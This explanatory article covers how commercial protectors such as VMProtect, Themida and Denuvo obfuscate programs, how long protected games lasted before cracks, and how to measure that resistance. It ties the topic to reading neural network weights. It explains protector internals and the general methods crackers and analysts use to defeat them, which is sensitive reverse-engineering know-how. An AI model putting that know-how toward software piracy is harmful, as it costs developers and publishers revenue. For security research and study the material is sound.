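# How long commercial software protectors resist cracking, and what that says about reading trained neural networks

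## What is a software protector, and what counts as cracking one?

A software protector is a commercial tool that rewrites a finished program to make it hard for anyone with a copy to read or alter. Software companies buy protectors to stop people from running a program without paying and to keep rivals from learning how it works. Game publishers buy them to keep free copies off the internet while a new game is selling. Criminals also use them to hide what a malicious program does from analysts. People who defeat this protection are called crackers, and the altered program they distribute is called a crack.

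Cracking a protector can also be compared with reading a trained neural network. The network's behavior depends on its weights, the numbers set during training, and working out what they compute is hard even for someone who has all of them. This difficulty is a by-product of training, whereas a protector makes a program hard to read on purpose. How long protectors have lasted, and how much effort it took to crack them, can help us judge how hard weights are to read.

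### From source code to binary, and back

Programmers write source code, which is text with named variables, recognizable structure and comments for colleagues. A processor can't run this text directly, so a compiler first translates it into machine code, a long series of very small instructions such as fetching a number, adding two numbers, comparing them or jumping to another place in the program. The compiler produces several files of machine code, as Oreans' *Themida Overview* explains, and a further step links them into the program that customers receive. That program is a binary, which means machine code shipped without its source. It no longer contains the comments or, usually, most of the names, but it still contains everything the processor needs to run it, and therefore everything the program does.

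*Towards LLM-Resistant Software Protection*, by Nishizaka, Fujiwara and colleagues, defines reverse engineering as recovering what a system does, or its specification, from an existing implementation, often without the source code. The simplest tool for this is a disassembler, which prints a binary's machine code in readable notation, one short line per instruction. A decompiler goes further and reconstructs something like the original source code, with loops and conditions, though it has to make up names for the variables. Both can work without running the program, an approach analysts call static analysis.

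Dynamic analysis uses a debugger, which runs the program and lets the analyst pause it at any instruction, inspect memory, change a value and resume. Analysts alternate between static and dynamic analysis, forming a guess from the listing and testing it on the running program. They seldom need to read the whole listing. For example, if a program stops working after thirty days, the listing probably contains a comparison with the number thirty or a stored date, and a jump that depends on the result.

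### Why vendors sell delay

Encryption does not reliably hide a program from the customers who run it. A cipher normally protects a message from outsiders, while the sender and the recipient both hold the key. A software vendor, however, wants to hide the program from the customer, who must be able to run it. Oreans, which sells a protector itself, concedes that however strong the cipher, the program must eventually decrypt itself so that the processor can run it, and attackers then copy the decrypted code out of memory. VMProtect warns in its user manual that the same method works against packing, a form of compression that the program undoes when it starts.

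The owner of the computer also controls everything around the program, including the operating system and the debugger. A protected program can look for a debugger and refuse to run if it finds one, but that check is code on the owner's machine, so the owner can find and disable it. Stronger protectors avoid restoring the original code by using virtualization obfuscation, which replaces machine code with instructions for an invented processor and adds an interpreter to run them. The interpreter and the invented instructions are still on the owner's disk, where anyone with enough patience can study them.

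Protector vendors mostly sell a delay before the software is cracked. VMProtect opens its manual by admitting that no existing system gives absolute security, and it describes the aim as making a crack so laborious that nobody thinks it worth the effort. The people behind Denuvo, a protector for games, have said much the same for years. In MCV's *Denuvo on fighting the war against piracy*, from around October 2016, the sales and marketing director Thomas Goebl said that unbreakable protection does not exist and that the aim was to prevent early cracks. Reinhard Blaukovitsch, who ran the company, told PCGamesInsider.biz in 2017 that no offline copy protection for PC games had ever been uncrackable or ever would be. In GamesIndustry.biz's *Denuvo*, from 2018, the sales director Elmar Fischer said the goal was to protect a game's first sales.

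These admissions deserve more weight than the advertising, though vendors have their own reasons for modesty. Goebl said he wanted to manage his clients' expectations. Oreans promises that its technology "defeats all current cracking tools", but the same text explains why encrypted programs end up decrypted in memory.

Delaying a crack earns a game publisher money because some people who cannot get a free copy in the first weeks will buy the game. Neither Fischer nor his colleague at the parent company could say how many. The first crack matters far more than later ones, since copies of a game are nearly identical and one crack works for everybody who downloads it. A business program has no launch rush, so its protection has to hold until the people interested in cracking it give up, or at least until the next version.

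### Who makes VMProtect, Themida and Denuvo

VMProtect is made by a Russian company, and its own source code leaked twice within a year (Cimpanu, 2023, *VMProtect source code leaks (again)*). Version 1.0 came out on 9 March 2005, according to the change log on the company's site (VMProtect, 2005). The company sells licences to both individuals and companies, and the tool protects programs for Windows, Linux, macOS and Android. In July 2025, a forum user, albertm, reported in *Region availability* that the shop had refused their order. The site's administrator replied that the company does not sell to the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Japan or four other countries.

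Themida, from Oreans Technologies, protects Windows programs. A licence costs 249 euros for a lone developer and 499 euros for a company with several. Themida is about as old as VMProtect. Its published change log goes back at least to May 2006, and Oreans was still releasing new versions in August 2026.

Denuvo, by contrast, sells mainly to game publishers. Its anti-tamper protection makes a program fail if someone alters it or runs it without a valid licence. The company is based in Salzburg, and its founders came from a Sony subsidiary that had made SecuROM, an earlier copy protection. Irdeto (2018), a digital security company, announced that it had bought Denuvo, and said that Denuvo was founded in 2013, had 45 staff, and counted Electronic Arts, Ubisoft and Warner Bros among its customers. The first game with Denuvo's protection, *FIFA 15*, came out in September 2014. Irdeto belongs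 to the French television group Canal+ (Roseveare, 2026, *Gallant appointed Irdeto CEO*) and was still its subsidiary in September 2026 (Choppin, 2026, *Irdeto (Canal+) : Stéphane Baumier nommé président du conseil de surveillance*).

### Four things an attacker may want

"Cracking" can mean several things, some of which require the attacker to understand much more than others. To compare them, imagine a photo editor that checks a licence when it starts. It adds the computer's serial number to the customer's licence number, divides the sum by 17 and unlocks if the remainder is 13. (The rule is a variation on a password exercise in VMProtect's manual, and real checks are far more elaborate.) A customer whose computer has serial number 100 receives licence number 15. The sum is 115 and the remainder is 13, so the editor opens. A friend then copies the editor and the licence to a computer with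 serial number 200. The sum is now 215 and the remainder is 11, so the editor stays locked.

A bypass leaves the program unchanged and supplies the values that its checks accept. The friend makes the second computer report its serial number as 100, so the check runs as the vendor intended and passes. The friend learns only that the program checks the serial number and that 100 is accepted, without ever encountering the number 17.

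A removal crack is an altered copy of the program in which someone has removed or disabled the checks. Here the friend changes the editor so that its check reports a valid licence whatever the numbers are. VMProtect's manual describes such a case as a warning to developers. The attacker overwrites the beginning of the check so that it returns "yes" at once. To do this, the attacker needs to know where the check is and what the program does with the result, but not how the program tests a key.

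Developers can make this harder by putting something the program needs inside the check, such as the command that creates its window, as the VMProtect manual recommends. An attacker who only forces a "yes" then gets a program without a window. The attacker could still notice what is missing and put it back without knowing the rule about 17 and 13, so the manual overstates the case when it says the attacker must now analyze the check in every detail. But the attacker does have more code to read, and if a hundred such checks were spread through a large game, reading could become most of the work.

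The third goal is to devirtualize chosen functions. Suppose the vendor has virtualized the licence check, so that a disassembler shows only an interpreter running invented instructions. Devirtualization turns those instructions back into ordinary, readable code, which adds the serial and licence numbers, divides by 17 and compares the remainder with 13. The attacker can then calculate that the computer with serial number 200 needs licence number 17, and can issue a working licence for any other computer without modifying the program. This reveals nothing more about the rest of the editor, such as how it sharpens a photograph.

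A full account of the program would cover that too. It would explain how every part works and what the editor will do with any photograph on any date, including behavior its makers forgot or chose not to mention. Hardly any crackers want such an account. It is hard to produce even for unprotected programs, since companies that have the source code of their own products keep finding faults in them years after release.

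This order, from bypass to full account, ranks cracks by how much the attacker learns about the program, and it is a poor guide to effort. A bypass may take deep knowledge of processors and operating systems and still reveal almost nothing about the program it defeats. Not all attackers start with a bypass. Somebody who wants to play a game for free is content with a bypass or a removal crack, but an analyst who has to find out what a malicious program does gains nothing from just getting it to run. Rolles addressed the analyst's problem in *Unpacking Virtualization Obfuscators* (2009), which reported that nearly every malware sample came in a protective wrapping that analysts had to remove before they could begin static analysis, and set out a way to undo virtualization.

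### Days, working hours and money

Resistance to any of these attacks can be measured in calendar time, working hours, or money or computing. The games press reports calendar time, usually as time to first crack, which is the number of days from a program's release to the first public removal crack or bypass. Working hours are the time people spend on the attack. Money or computing is what the attack uses in wages, rented machines and software fees.

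The three can easily differ. Suppose two games ship with the same version of the same protector. The first is a famous title, and three people work on it ten hours a day from its release, cracking it after 14 days and 420 hours of work. The second is an obscure strategy game that nobody tries to crack for almost a year. Then one fan, using the method the other three worked out, cracks it in 30 hours and publishes the crack on day 364. The second game lasted 26 times as long as the first but took only a fourteenth of the working hours to crack. Much of the difference between 14 days and 364 comes from how many people wanted the game.

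Blaukovitsch told PCGamesInsider.biz that more than 40 per cent of the games with Denuvo's protection since November 2016 were still uncracked a little over half a year later. That may reflect strong protection, but the count also includes any game that had been out for only a few weeks or that no cracker was interested in. He added that many updates remained uncracked, so a game can count as cracked even when its current version has not been.

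Sources can disagree even about when a game was cracked. GamesIndustry.biz wrote in 2018 that the protection on *Rise of the Tomb Raider* had lasted less than three weeks. MCV had reported in 2016 that a pirated copy was circulating 193 days after launch, following rumours of a bypass the month before. MCV's figure is more credible because it was published in the year of the crack and is consistent with the earlier rumours.

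Working hours are a better measure of the protection itself, but crackers rarely publish them, and the hours depend on who is working. Nishizaka and colleagues timed AI agents, language models that operate disassemblers and debuggers by themselves, on 24 puzzles from hacking competitions. One puzzle took Anthropic's Claude Code 3 minutes and OpenAI's Codex CLI 20 minutes, with the same tools. Human analysts surely differ at least as much, so a figure in hours means little unless we know how skilled and experienced the analyst was.

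Money can measure a person's time and a machine's on one scale. An attacker might spend an hour writing a program that tries possible keys, then run it on a thousand rented processors for a week. That takes one working hour, seven calendar days and 168,000 hours of processor time, and only the processor time would cost much. But many crackers work for nothing, for sport or for standing among their peers, so any price put on their labour is an estimate of what someone else would have charged.

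## How do VMProtect, Themida and Denuvo make a program hard to read?

VMProtect, Themida and Denuvo all rely on virtualization obfuscation, as does most copy protection for games, according to *Loki* (2022), a paper on hardening the technique. The protector translates chosen pieces of machine code into bytecode, invented instructions that an interpreter runs, and discards the originals.

### One addition on an invented processor

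Most of what the public knows about VMProtect's internals comes from outsiders who took protected programs apart. Back Engineering, a group that specializes in reverse engineering, published a very detailed account of version 2 in *VMProtect 2* (2021). Later versions keep the same basic design.

Ordinary machine code keeps the values it is working on in registers, which are small storage slots inside the processor, and on the stack, an area of memory from which the program takes the newest value first. The invented processor also has registers and a stack, both held in memory. VMProtect 3.5 places both inside the program's ordinary stack, as Kim, Lee and Cho found in *A Core-Structure-Based Automated Deobfuscation Tool for Commercial Virtualization Obfuscation Analysis* (2026).

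In a virtualized function, a short stub replaces the original code. When the program reaches the stub, the stub puts the encrypted address of the function's bytecode on the stack and jumps to the interpreter. The interpreter saves the contents of the real registers, decrypts the address, sets aside memory for the virtual registers and reads the first byte of bytecode. It decrypts this byte to get a number, then looks the number up in a table to find the right handler, which is the piece of machine code that carries out one kind of invented instruction, such as adding two values. When the handler has finished, the interpreter moves on to the next byte.

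Suppose the function is the photo editor's licence check, which has to add serial number 100 to licence number 15. A real processor does this in one instruction. In the version of VMProtect that Rolles studied in 2009, it took five:

| Invented instruction | What its handler does | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Push register 1 | Copies the serial number to the stack | 100 |
| Push register 2 | Copies the licence number to the stack | 100, 15 |
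| Add | Replaces both numbers with their sum and the flags | 115, flags |
| Pop to register 3 | Stores the flags | 115 |
| Pop to register 1 | Stores the sum | empty |

The flags record facts about the processor's last result, such as whether it was zero. The function's bytecode ends with an exit instruction, whose handler copies the values back into the real registers and returns to ordinary code. The protected function produces the same result as the original but takes longer. In a test by Kim and colleagues, a program that only added two numbers ran through 83 handlers.

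Commercial protectors leave many instructions untranslated. In *Chosen-Instruction Attack Against Commercial Code Virtualization Obfuscators*, Li, Jia and colleagues tested 1,584 Intel processor instructions on four commercial products and found 760 that none of the four would virtualize. Some are complicated. Others request information from the hardware or operating system that the interpreter cannot supply itself. In these cases the interpreter exits, lets the real processor run the original instruction and then resumes, which leaves that instruction readable.

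VMProtect also encrypts the bytecode with a key that changes after every instruction, so the same bytecode can stand for different instructions. A simplified version with four-digit binary numbers uses XOR, which compares two numbers digit by digit and writes 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. Suppose the key is 0101 and the next piece of bytecode is 0110. XOR gives 0011, which is 3 in binary, so the interpreter runs handler 3. It then XORs the old key with that result to get the new key, 0110. If the next piece of bytecode is 0110 again, XOR now gives 0000, and the interpreter runs handler 0. VMProtect 2 uses eight-digit numbers and adds three more arithmetic steps, which vary from one protected program to the next.

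An analyst therefore can't start reading in the middle, or replace one instruction without garbling everything after it. But Back Engineering found that the key starts out as the address of the bytecode itself, so anyone who starts at the beginning can calculate every later key. The scheme hinders automatic tools more. VMProtect 3.5 uses the same changing key to hide constants, so a tool that tries to trace where a number came from will follow the key into unrelated code. When Li and colleagues virtualized a single instruction that adds 1, such a trace picked up 13 irrelevant handlers.

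### Removing the central loop

The dispatcher is the code that decrypts the next instruction and jumps to its handler. Older interpreters have a single dispatcher, and every handler jumps back to it. *The Next Generation of Virtualization Based Obfuscators*, a conference talk by Blazytko and Schloegel, showed a basic one made of four machine instructions. A single dispatcher is easy to find because the same few instructions appear between every two handlers in any recording of the program's run. Analysts can then pause the program each time it reaches the dispatcher and write down the invented instructions in order.

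In the threaded design, the protector puts a copy of the dispatcher at the end of every handler, so each handler calculates the address of the next one and jumps straight to it. The program still does the same calculation, but it no longer passes through a single central dispatcher. Li and colleagues found a central loop in VMProtect 2.13.8 and threaded code in version 3.5. Themida's Tiger interpreter is also threaded, and it contains fake dispatch loops to mislead tools that search for a real one.

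### Building the other operations from NOR

VMProtect's interpreter has fewer kinds of operation than a real processor and builds the missing ones out of those it has. The version that Rolles took apart had no handlers for NOT, AND, OR or XOR. It built them from NOR, which compares two numbers bit by bit and writes 1 only where both have a 0. An interpreter with a separate handler for each instruction would be fairly easy to read, since identifying a handler would reveal the original instruction, but identifying the NOR handler doesn't tell an analyst which of the four operations the original program used.

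Take a = 1100 and b = 1010. The other operations then come out as follows:

| Operation | Built from NOR | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NOT a (swap ones and zeros) | NOR(a, a) | 0011 |
| NOT b | NOR(b, b) | 0101 |
| a AND b (1 where both have 1) | NOR(NOT a, NOT b) | 1000 |
| a OR b (1 where either has 1) | NOT NOR(a, b) | 1110 |
| a XOR b (1 where they differ) | NOR(NOR(a, b), a AND b) | 0110 |

In the AND row, NOT a is 0011 and NOT b is 0101. Both have a 0 only in the first column, so their NOR is 1000, the same as 1100 AND 1010. XOR takes five NORs, not counting the instructions that move values to and from the stack. An analyst who sees five NORs has to work out that together they make one XOR, and the next five may be something else.

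Subtraction was missing as well, and VMProtect built it from addition. One way is x − y = NOT((NOT x) + y). For 9 − 3 in four binary digits, x is 1001 and y is 0011. NOT x is 0110, or 6, and adding 3 gives 9, or 1001. Applying NOT again gives 0110, or 6, which is correct. The rule works because NOT x in four digits is always 15 − x, so adding y and applying NOT again gives 15 − (15 − x + y), which is x − y.

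Later versions of VMProtect have more ways to build an instruction from handlers. Li and colleagues found that VMProtect 3.5 can turn 116 of the instructions they tested into combinations of handlers, some in more than one way. (The two combinations they print for XOR must be misprints, as one always gives all zeros and the other all ones.) But the number of combinations is limited, and VMProtect reuses them from version to version, so an analyst can collect them.

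### Disguised arithmetic, junk and checks

A mixed Boolean-arithmetic expression combines ordinary arithmetic with bitwise operations such as AND and XOR, which act on each binary column separately. One example is the identity x + y = (x XOR y) + 2 × (x AND y). With x = 5 (0101) and y = 3 (0011), x XOR y is 0110, or 6, and x AND y is 0001, or 1. The right-hand side is therefore 6 + 2 × 1 = 8, which equals 5 + 3. The identity holds because XOR adds each column without carrying, AND marks the columns that produce a carry, and doubling moves each carry one place to the left.

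The right-hand side still contains a plus sign, so the same rule can be applied again. The numbers to add are now 6 (0110) and 2 (0010). Their XOR is 4, their AND is 2, and 4 + 2 × 2 is again 8. One addition has become seven operations, and a protector can keep repeating the step for as long as the customer tolerates the delay. This is meant to hinder symbolic execution, which runs code on unknowns such as x and y to obtain a formula for what it computes. The attacker's tool still obtains a correct formula, but it may be a page long instead of just "x + y".

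Junk code is a cruder technique in which the protector inserts instructions whose results the program never uses, such as one that changes a register just before another overwrites it. The protector also adds conditional jumps whose two branches do the same useful work. In one sample exit routine that Back Engineering published, 36 of the 52 instructions were junk. The group says this sort of junk is easy to remove by hand, although an analyst may lose patience when every handler is full of it.

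Packing is weak on its own but more useful when combined with virtualization. Li and colleagues noticed that commercial protectors also virtualize their own unpacking code. An analyst may therefore find several virtualized areas in a program and spend days on one that contains only unpacking code.

VMProtect and Themida also check for debuggers. Both the checks and the tools for evading them go out of date. *Defeating VMProtect's Latest Tricks* (Eckardt, 2023) starts with a piece of malware protected with VMProtect 3.6 or later, on which ScyllaHide, a tool for hiding debuggers, no longer worked. Oreans's change log (2026) lists a new debugger check in the July 2025 release of Themida.

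The protector also generates a new interpreter for every build. If a developer protects the same program twice with Themida's Tiger machine, the two copies have different registers, handlers and instruction numbers, according to the *Virtual Machine* page of Oreans' product manual. A given byte might mean addition in one copy and multiplication in the other. Each interpreter includes only the handlers its program needs, so no single program contains the whole invented language.

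This stops an attacker from reusing a finished crack, but much of what they learned in making it still applies. Oreans concedes that all Tiger machines share an internal skeleton, which a cracker can study first and then look for in each variation. Oreans therefore sells several architectures, which it says differ from each other as much as an Intel processor does from an ARM one. It also advises developers to change architecture occasionally if crackers have been attacking their program for a while.

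### How Themida differs from VMProtect

VMProtect and Themida have the same general design, but VMProtect keeps the interpreter's registers and stack on the program's ordinary stack, while Themida keeps them in a part of the binary itself. According to *Static Devirtualization of Themida* (IDontCode and naci, 2026), this allows Themida to nest interpreters. The handlers of one interpreter are themselves bytecode for a second one, so an analyst has to work through the second before the first becomes visible.

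Nesting interpreters multiplies the running time as well as the difficulty of reading the program. If one interpreter runs 100 instructions for each original one, two nested interpreters run 10,000. *How to Kill Symbolic Deobfuscation for Free* (2019) reports a prohibitive slowdown from nested virtualization in its experiments.

Themida translates instructions more literally than VMProtect. Li and colleagues tested three of its interpreters and found that an addition was always translated to a handler that adds, and an XOR to one that XORs. Higher protection levels of the Tiger machine only added more junk around the same core. Themida compensates with decoys. Besides the fake dispatch loops, it inserts sequences that look like entries to and exits from the interpreter, which mislead tools searching for where virtualized code begins. In these tests, VMProtect had no such decoys and instead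 disguised the real entries and exits.

*XuanJia* (Zou, Gong and colleagues, 2026) points out that VMProtect and Code Virtualizer, another Oreans product, do not protect the table that Windows must read to clean up when a function fails with an error. The decompiler IDA Pro could use this table to reconstruct the error handling of functions that VMProtect had virtualized.

### Denuvo's tickets

Irdeto publishes little about how Denuvo works. Players can see that a game must contact a server and that it limits how many computers they can activate it on. All further detail comes from people who have taken protected games apart, or from writers who don't say how they know.

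The best public evidence is a 2024 study of *Hogwarts Legacy* by Maurice Heumann, a developer of copy protection. According to Tom's Hardware's *DRM developer hacks Denuvo DRM after six months of detective work*, the process begins with a fingerprint of the player's computer. Once proof of purchase from the online shop Steam has been verified, Denuvo issues a licence ticket, which Heumann calls a token, that works only on a computer with exactly that fingerprint. While the game runs, it uses the ticket to decrypt certain values it needs and rechecks the fingerprint from time to time.

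A made-up racing game shows why this is harder to remove than a yes-or-no check. The game needs the number 4 because its cars have four wheels. The publisher leaves the 4 out and has the code subtract the computer's serial number from a number in the ticket. On a computer with serial number 100, the ticket contains 104 and the result is 4. If someone copies the game and the ticket to a computer with serial number 200, the result is −96, which can't be a number of wheels. The code contains no yes-or-no comparison for an attacker to overwrite. A player with a valid licence could still watch the game run and write down the 4, so the protection depends on how many such numbers there are and how hard they are to find.

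SecurityLab, a Russian security site, published a more detailed description in July 2026. According to the article, checks run in menus, while levels load and during fights. One check calculates a value, another uses it as a key, and a third decrypts a piece of code that disappears from memory after use. If an attacker removes one check, the game may crash minutes later in a different place. This fits what Heumann found, but the article cites no sources and doesn't identify the games or versions it describes.

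Denuvo also virtualizes parts of its code. Tom's Hardware's *A brief history of Denuvo DRM and the new hypervisor bypass* dates the addition of a VMProtect layer to around 2018, though Li and colleagues cite a VMProtect notice about Denuvo from June 2017. Outsiders can't tell how much of a current game Denuvo virtualizes without reverse-engineering that game, and one study of a game from 2023 is weak evidence for the versions on sale now.

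### What the defender pays

These protections make programs slower. Zou and colleagues virtualized five small programs that encrypt data or compute checksums, ran each 10,000 times, and compared the average time with that of the unprotected originals. They tested VMProtect 3.9.4, Code Virtualizer 3.1.4.0 (which has shared its interpreters with Themida), and XuanJia, a protector they built themselves.

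| Protector and setting | Times slower | Times larger on disk |
|---|---|---|
| VMProtect, virtualization | 6,696 to 19,120 | 142 to 188 |
| VMProtect, ultra | 10,241 to 36,431 | 204 to 234 |
| Code Virtualizer, Fish White | 2,485 to 10,979 | 39 to 49 |
| Code Virtualizer, Dolphin Black | 3,156 to 12,441 | 68 to 82 |
| XuanJia, basic version | 121 to 337 | 2 to 10 |

XuanJia lacks most of the extra layers that commercial tools add, so it is a useful baseline, though not necessarily a better product. An interpreter alone slows a program by a factor of a few hundred at most here, so most of the commercial tools' slowdown probably comes from those extra layers. The growth in file size looks worse than it would for a large program because the original programs were tiny.

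No vendor could sell a whole program that runs 7,000 times slower, so developers virtualize only selected functions. Even a function that takes up a ten-thousandth of a program's running time adds 70% to the total if virtualization makes it 7,000 times slower. Virtualization therefore suits a licence check that runs once at startup, but not the code that draws each frame of a game. Oreans' *Which Macros should I use?* recommends a light interpreter for code that must run fast, and a heavy one only where the slowdown is acceptable.

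Virtualization can also make programs less reliable. *Translingual Obfuscation* (2016) tested Code Virtualizer at its fastest and weakest setting, gradually obfuscating more of each program. With 30 per cent obfuscated, many programs that do heavy calculation were considerably slower. At 40 per cent, Code Virtualizer no longer worked reliably on most of the test programs. Li and colleagues had to leave out Oreans' Dolphin interpreter because both Themida and Code Virtualizer crashed at random when using it.

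Whether Denuvo slows games down is disputed. Players complain of stuttering and lower frame rates, sometimes bad enough to spoil a game on a weak computer. Tom's Hardware reports these complaints without figures, along with Denuvo's denial that it affects performance. Heumann's tests on *Hogwarts Legacy* support that denial, according to The FPS Review's *Dev Spends Months Cracking Denuvo in Hogwarts Legacy*, but they cover only one game.

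Both sides could be right about different games, since developers choose which functions to protect. A stutter can also barely change the average frame rate. At 60 frames per second, each frame lasts about 17 milliseconds. A virtualized check that takes 7 milliseconds and runs every ten seconds would lower the average by less than a tenth of a per cent, but it would make one frame visibly late. The fairest test would compare the same game with and without Denuvo, frame by frame. This is possible for *Resident Evil Village*, *NieR: Automata* and other games from which publishers have removed Denuvo, as long as the update that removed it didn't otherwise change how the game runs.

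## How long have protected games lasted before a removal crack appeared?

Some protected games have lasted more than two and a half years before a removal crack appeared, and crackers have removed the protection from others before release. The dates come mostly from the games press and from the crackers, who sign their releases for credit. The times below are only for removal cracks, not for the bypasses that cut the wait to hours for many games in 2026.

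### StarForce and the years before Denuvo

Before Denuvo, the best-known game to go a long time without being cracked was Ubisoft's *Splinter Cell: Chaos Theory*. It came out in March 2005 with StarForce 3, which checked whether the player had the original disc. A group named Reloaded published the first crack on 26 May 2006. *DRM can be effective* (2010), a blog post by the small game studio Wolfire, gives the time as 422 days. Counting from 28 March 2005 gives 424 days, and the difference is probably due to release dates that varied by country.

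StarForce delayed the crack, but it also caused problems for honest customers. It secretly installed drivers that run with the operating system's privileges, and players reported crashes, slowdowns and new security holes. According to Wolfire, Ubisoft dropped StarForce after the crack and promised never to use it again.

Most games of the period were cracked much faster. Grimshaw (2010), in *How many days is a PC Game Pirate free?*, found that crackers had broken the protection on 63% of the games in his sample by release day, 84% a day later and 92% after two days. He concedes that the sample was small, and he seems to have worked for a maker of protection. Apart from *Chaos Theory*, he could think of only four games that had lasted ten days or more. *Alone in the Dark* lasted the longest of the four, at 55 days.

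Grimshaw reports that SecuROM's online activation lasted 10 days on *BioShock* in 2007 and 55 days on *Alone in the Dark* in 2008. These figures fit poorly with his otherwise plausible explanation that a new scheme holds while crackers are unfamiliar with it and weakens with each further game that uses it.

Grimshaw also knew of no removal crack for two expansions to *The Sims 2*. Pirates could already play both through a bypass, and he guesses that the cracking groups were too busy or forgot.

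### Twenty games from 2005 to 2026

The table lists the earliest removal crack on record for 20 games. "By" marks the date of a press report, so the crack may be slightly older. A minus sign means the crack came out before the game.

| Game | Protection | Release | First removal crack | Days | Cracker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Splinter Cell: Chaos Theory* | StarForce 3 | 28 Mar 2005 | 26 May 2006 | 424 | Reloaded |
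| *Dragon Age: Inquisition* | Denuvo | 18 Nov 2014 | Dec 2014 | about 14 | 3DM |
| *Rise of the Tomb Raider* | Denuvo | 28 Jan 2016 | Aug 2016 | 193 | CPY |
| *Total War: Warhammer II* | Denuvo | 28 Sep 2017 | within a day | 0–1 | – |
| *FIFA 18* | Denuvo | 29 Sep 2017 | within a day | 0–1 | – |
| *Middle-earth: Shadow of War* | Denuvo | 10 Oct 2017 | within a day | 0–1 | – |
| *South Park: The Fractured but Whole* | Denuvo | 17 Oct 2017 | within a day | 0–1 | – |
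| *Assassin's Creed Origins* | Denuvo, VMProtect and Ubisoft's own | 27 Oct 2017 | by 4 Feb 2018 | 100 | CPY |
| *Final Fantasy XV* | Denuvo | 6 Mar 2018 | 2 Mar 2018 | −4 | – |
| *Far Cry 5* | Denuvo | 27 Mar 2018 | Apr 2018 | 5–34 | CPY |
| *Hitman 2* | Denuvo | 13 Nov 2018 | 10 Nov 2018 | −3 | – |
| *Metro Exodus* | Denuvo | 15 Feb 2019 | Feb 2019 | up to 7 | – |
| *Hogwarts Legacy* | Denuvo | 10 Feb 2023 | Feb 2023 | under 14 | Empress |
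| *Persona 3 Reload* | Denuvo | 2 Feb 2024 | 5 Sep 2026 | 946 | voices38 |
| *Star Wars Outlaws* | Denuvo | 30 Aug 2024 | 5 Sep 2026 | 736 | voices38 |
| *Metaphor: ReFantazio* | Denuvo | 11 Oct 2024 | Oct 2024 | 7 | – |
| *Doom: The Dark Ages* | Denuvo | 15 May 2025 | by 16 Mar 2026 | 305 | voices38 |
| *Mafia: The Old Country* | Denuvo | 8 Aug 2025 | 22 May 2026 | 287 | voices38 |
| *Resident Evil Requiem* | Denuvo | 27 Feb 2026 | by 10 Apr 2026 | 42 | voices38 |
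| *LEGO Batman: Legacy of the Dark Knight* | Denuvo | 22 May 2026 | 22 May 2026 | 0 | voices38 |

These games all made the news, and very fast and very slow cracks make the news more often than ordinary ones. The average of the days column is therefore not a reliable estimate of how long protection usually lasts.

The Chinese group 3DM was the first to crack Denuvo. On 1 December 2014 it announced that it had broken the protection of *FIFA 15*, *Lords of the Fallen* and *Dragon Age: Inquisition*. *FIFA 15* had been on sale for more than two months by then. The *Dragon Age* crack came only about two weeks after the game's release, but the whole effort had taken 3DM about a month, which was longer than crackers were used to.

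In January 2016 3DM's founder, who calls herself Bird Sister, said the group was giving up on cracking *Just Cause 3* and warned that pirates might soon have no new games to play. The group then stopped cracking for a year, officially to see whether sales would rise. Her forecast looked reasonable for some months, as *Rise of the Tomb Raider*, released that January, went uncracked for 193 days by MCV's count.

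By October 2017, however, crackers were defeating Denuvo within hours of a game's release. The Italian group CPY took about 100 days to crack *Assassin's Creed Origins*, which Ubisoft released that month with Denuvo wrapped in VMProtect and its own licence check added.

Such delays did not become normal. Crackers broke the protection on several big games of early 2019 within a week of release. They cracked two 2018 games before their release dates, and could do so with *Hitman 2* because customers who had preordered it could already download it. *Rage 2* was cracked at once in May 2019, but this was unrelated to Denuvo's strength, because the publisher sold an unprotected copy in its own shop while the Steam copy had Denuvo.

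Several groups had competed to crack Denuvo, but in the early 2020s much of the work came from one person, Empress, who was among the very few still able to do it. Empress published little after 2023 and announced retirement in late 2025. Quick cracks had become rare by October 2024, although *Metaphor: ReFantazio* was cracked that month after seven days. No Denuvo game from 2025 had a removal crack until March 2026, when an anonymous cracker named voices38 released one for *Doom: The Dark Ages*.

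### Why an average over cracked games misleads

An average over cracked games leaves out the games that nobody has cracked yet, which are often the ones that last longest. Suppose a publisher sells five games with the same protector. Crackers break three of them, on days 5, 30 and 100. The other two are still uncracked when last checked, one on day 60 and the other on day 400.

The three cracked games lasted a median of 30 days, but that understates how long the protector typically holds, because three of the five games lasted longer. Counting the last check of each uncracked game as a crack would raise the median to 60 days, which is also wrong, because both games may hold for years more.

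The Kaplan–Meier method solves this problem. Medical researchers use it for patients who are still alive when a study ends. For each day on which a game was cracked, the method calculates the share of games still under observation that survived that day. Multiplying these shares up to any given day gives the proportion of games that survive through that day.

| Day | Event | Games under observation | Estimated share surviving |
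|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Crack | 5 | 4/5 = 0.8 |
| 30 | Crack | 4 | 0.8 × 3/4 = 0.6 |
| 60 | Last seen uncracked | 3 | 0.6 |
| 100 | Crack | 2 | 0.6 × 1/2 = 0.3 |
| 400 | Last seen uncracked | 1 | 0.3 |

The game last seen on day 60 counts as a survivor on days 5 and 30, then drops out without counting as a crack. Only two games remain on day 100, so a single crack halves the curve from 0.6 to 0.3. The median is the day the curve first reaches 0.5 or less, which is day 100. That is more than three times the median for cracked games alone. The estimate is still very rough with five games, since one more crack on day 50 would have changed it a lot.

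The method also assumes that games that drop out would have been cracked at the same rate as those that stay, which can be false when publishers remove the protection. Sobiraj (2026), in *Voices38 brachte fünf Denuvo-Cracks auf einen Streich*, reports that the group RUNE released copies of *Dragon's Dogma 2* and *Dragon Quest VII Reimagined* shortly after their publishers removed Denuvo. Each game should leave the calculation on the day Denuvo was removed, because RUNE did not have to crack Denuvo. But if publishers first remove Denuvo from games that sell badly, and crackers ignore those same games, the games that remain are the ones crackers target most, and the curve falls too fast.

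The real record has this problem in two forms. Grouping games by release year makes recent protection look weak. Both 2026 games in the table have short times, but a game released in February 2026 that lasts two years can't enter a table of cracked games until 2028. Grouping games by the year of the crack produces the opposite error. The cracks of 2026 include *Persona 3 Reload*, at 946 days, which makes Denuvo look stronger in a year when its games were being cracked one after another. A fair comparison would follow every protected game from its release, including the ones that nobody writes about.

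### What a later crack is worth to a publisher

William Volckmann, an economist at the University of North Carolina, has estimated how much revenue publishers lose to cracks, a figure Denuvo's managers could not give in 2018. His *Revenue effects of Denuvo digital rights management on PC video games* (2024) covers 86 Denuvo-protected games released on Steam between September 2014 and the end of 2022. Steam does not publish sales, so Volckmann estimated them from the number of new reviews and, for single-player games, the number of people playing, according to KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release*.

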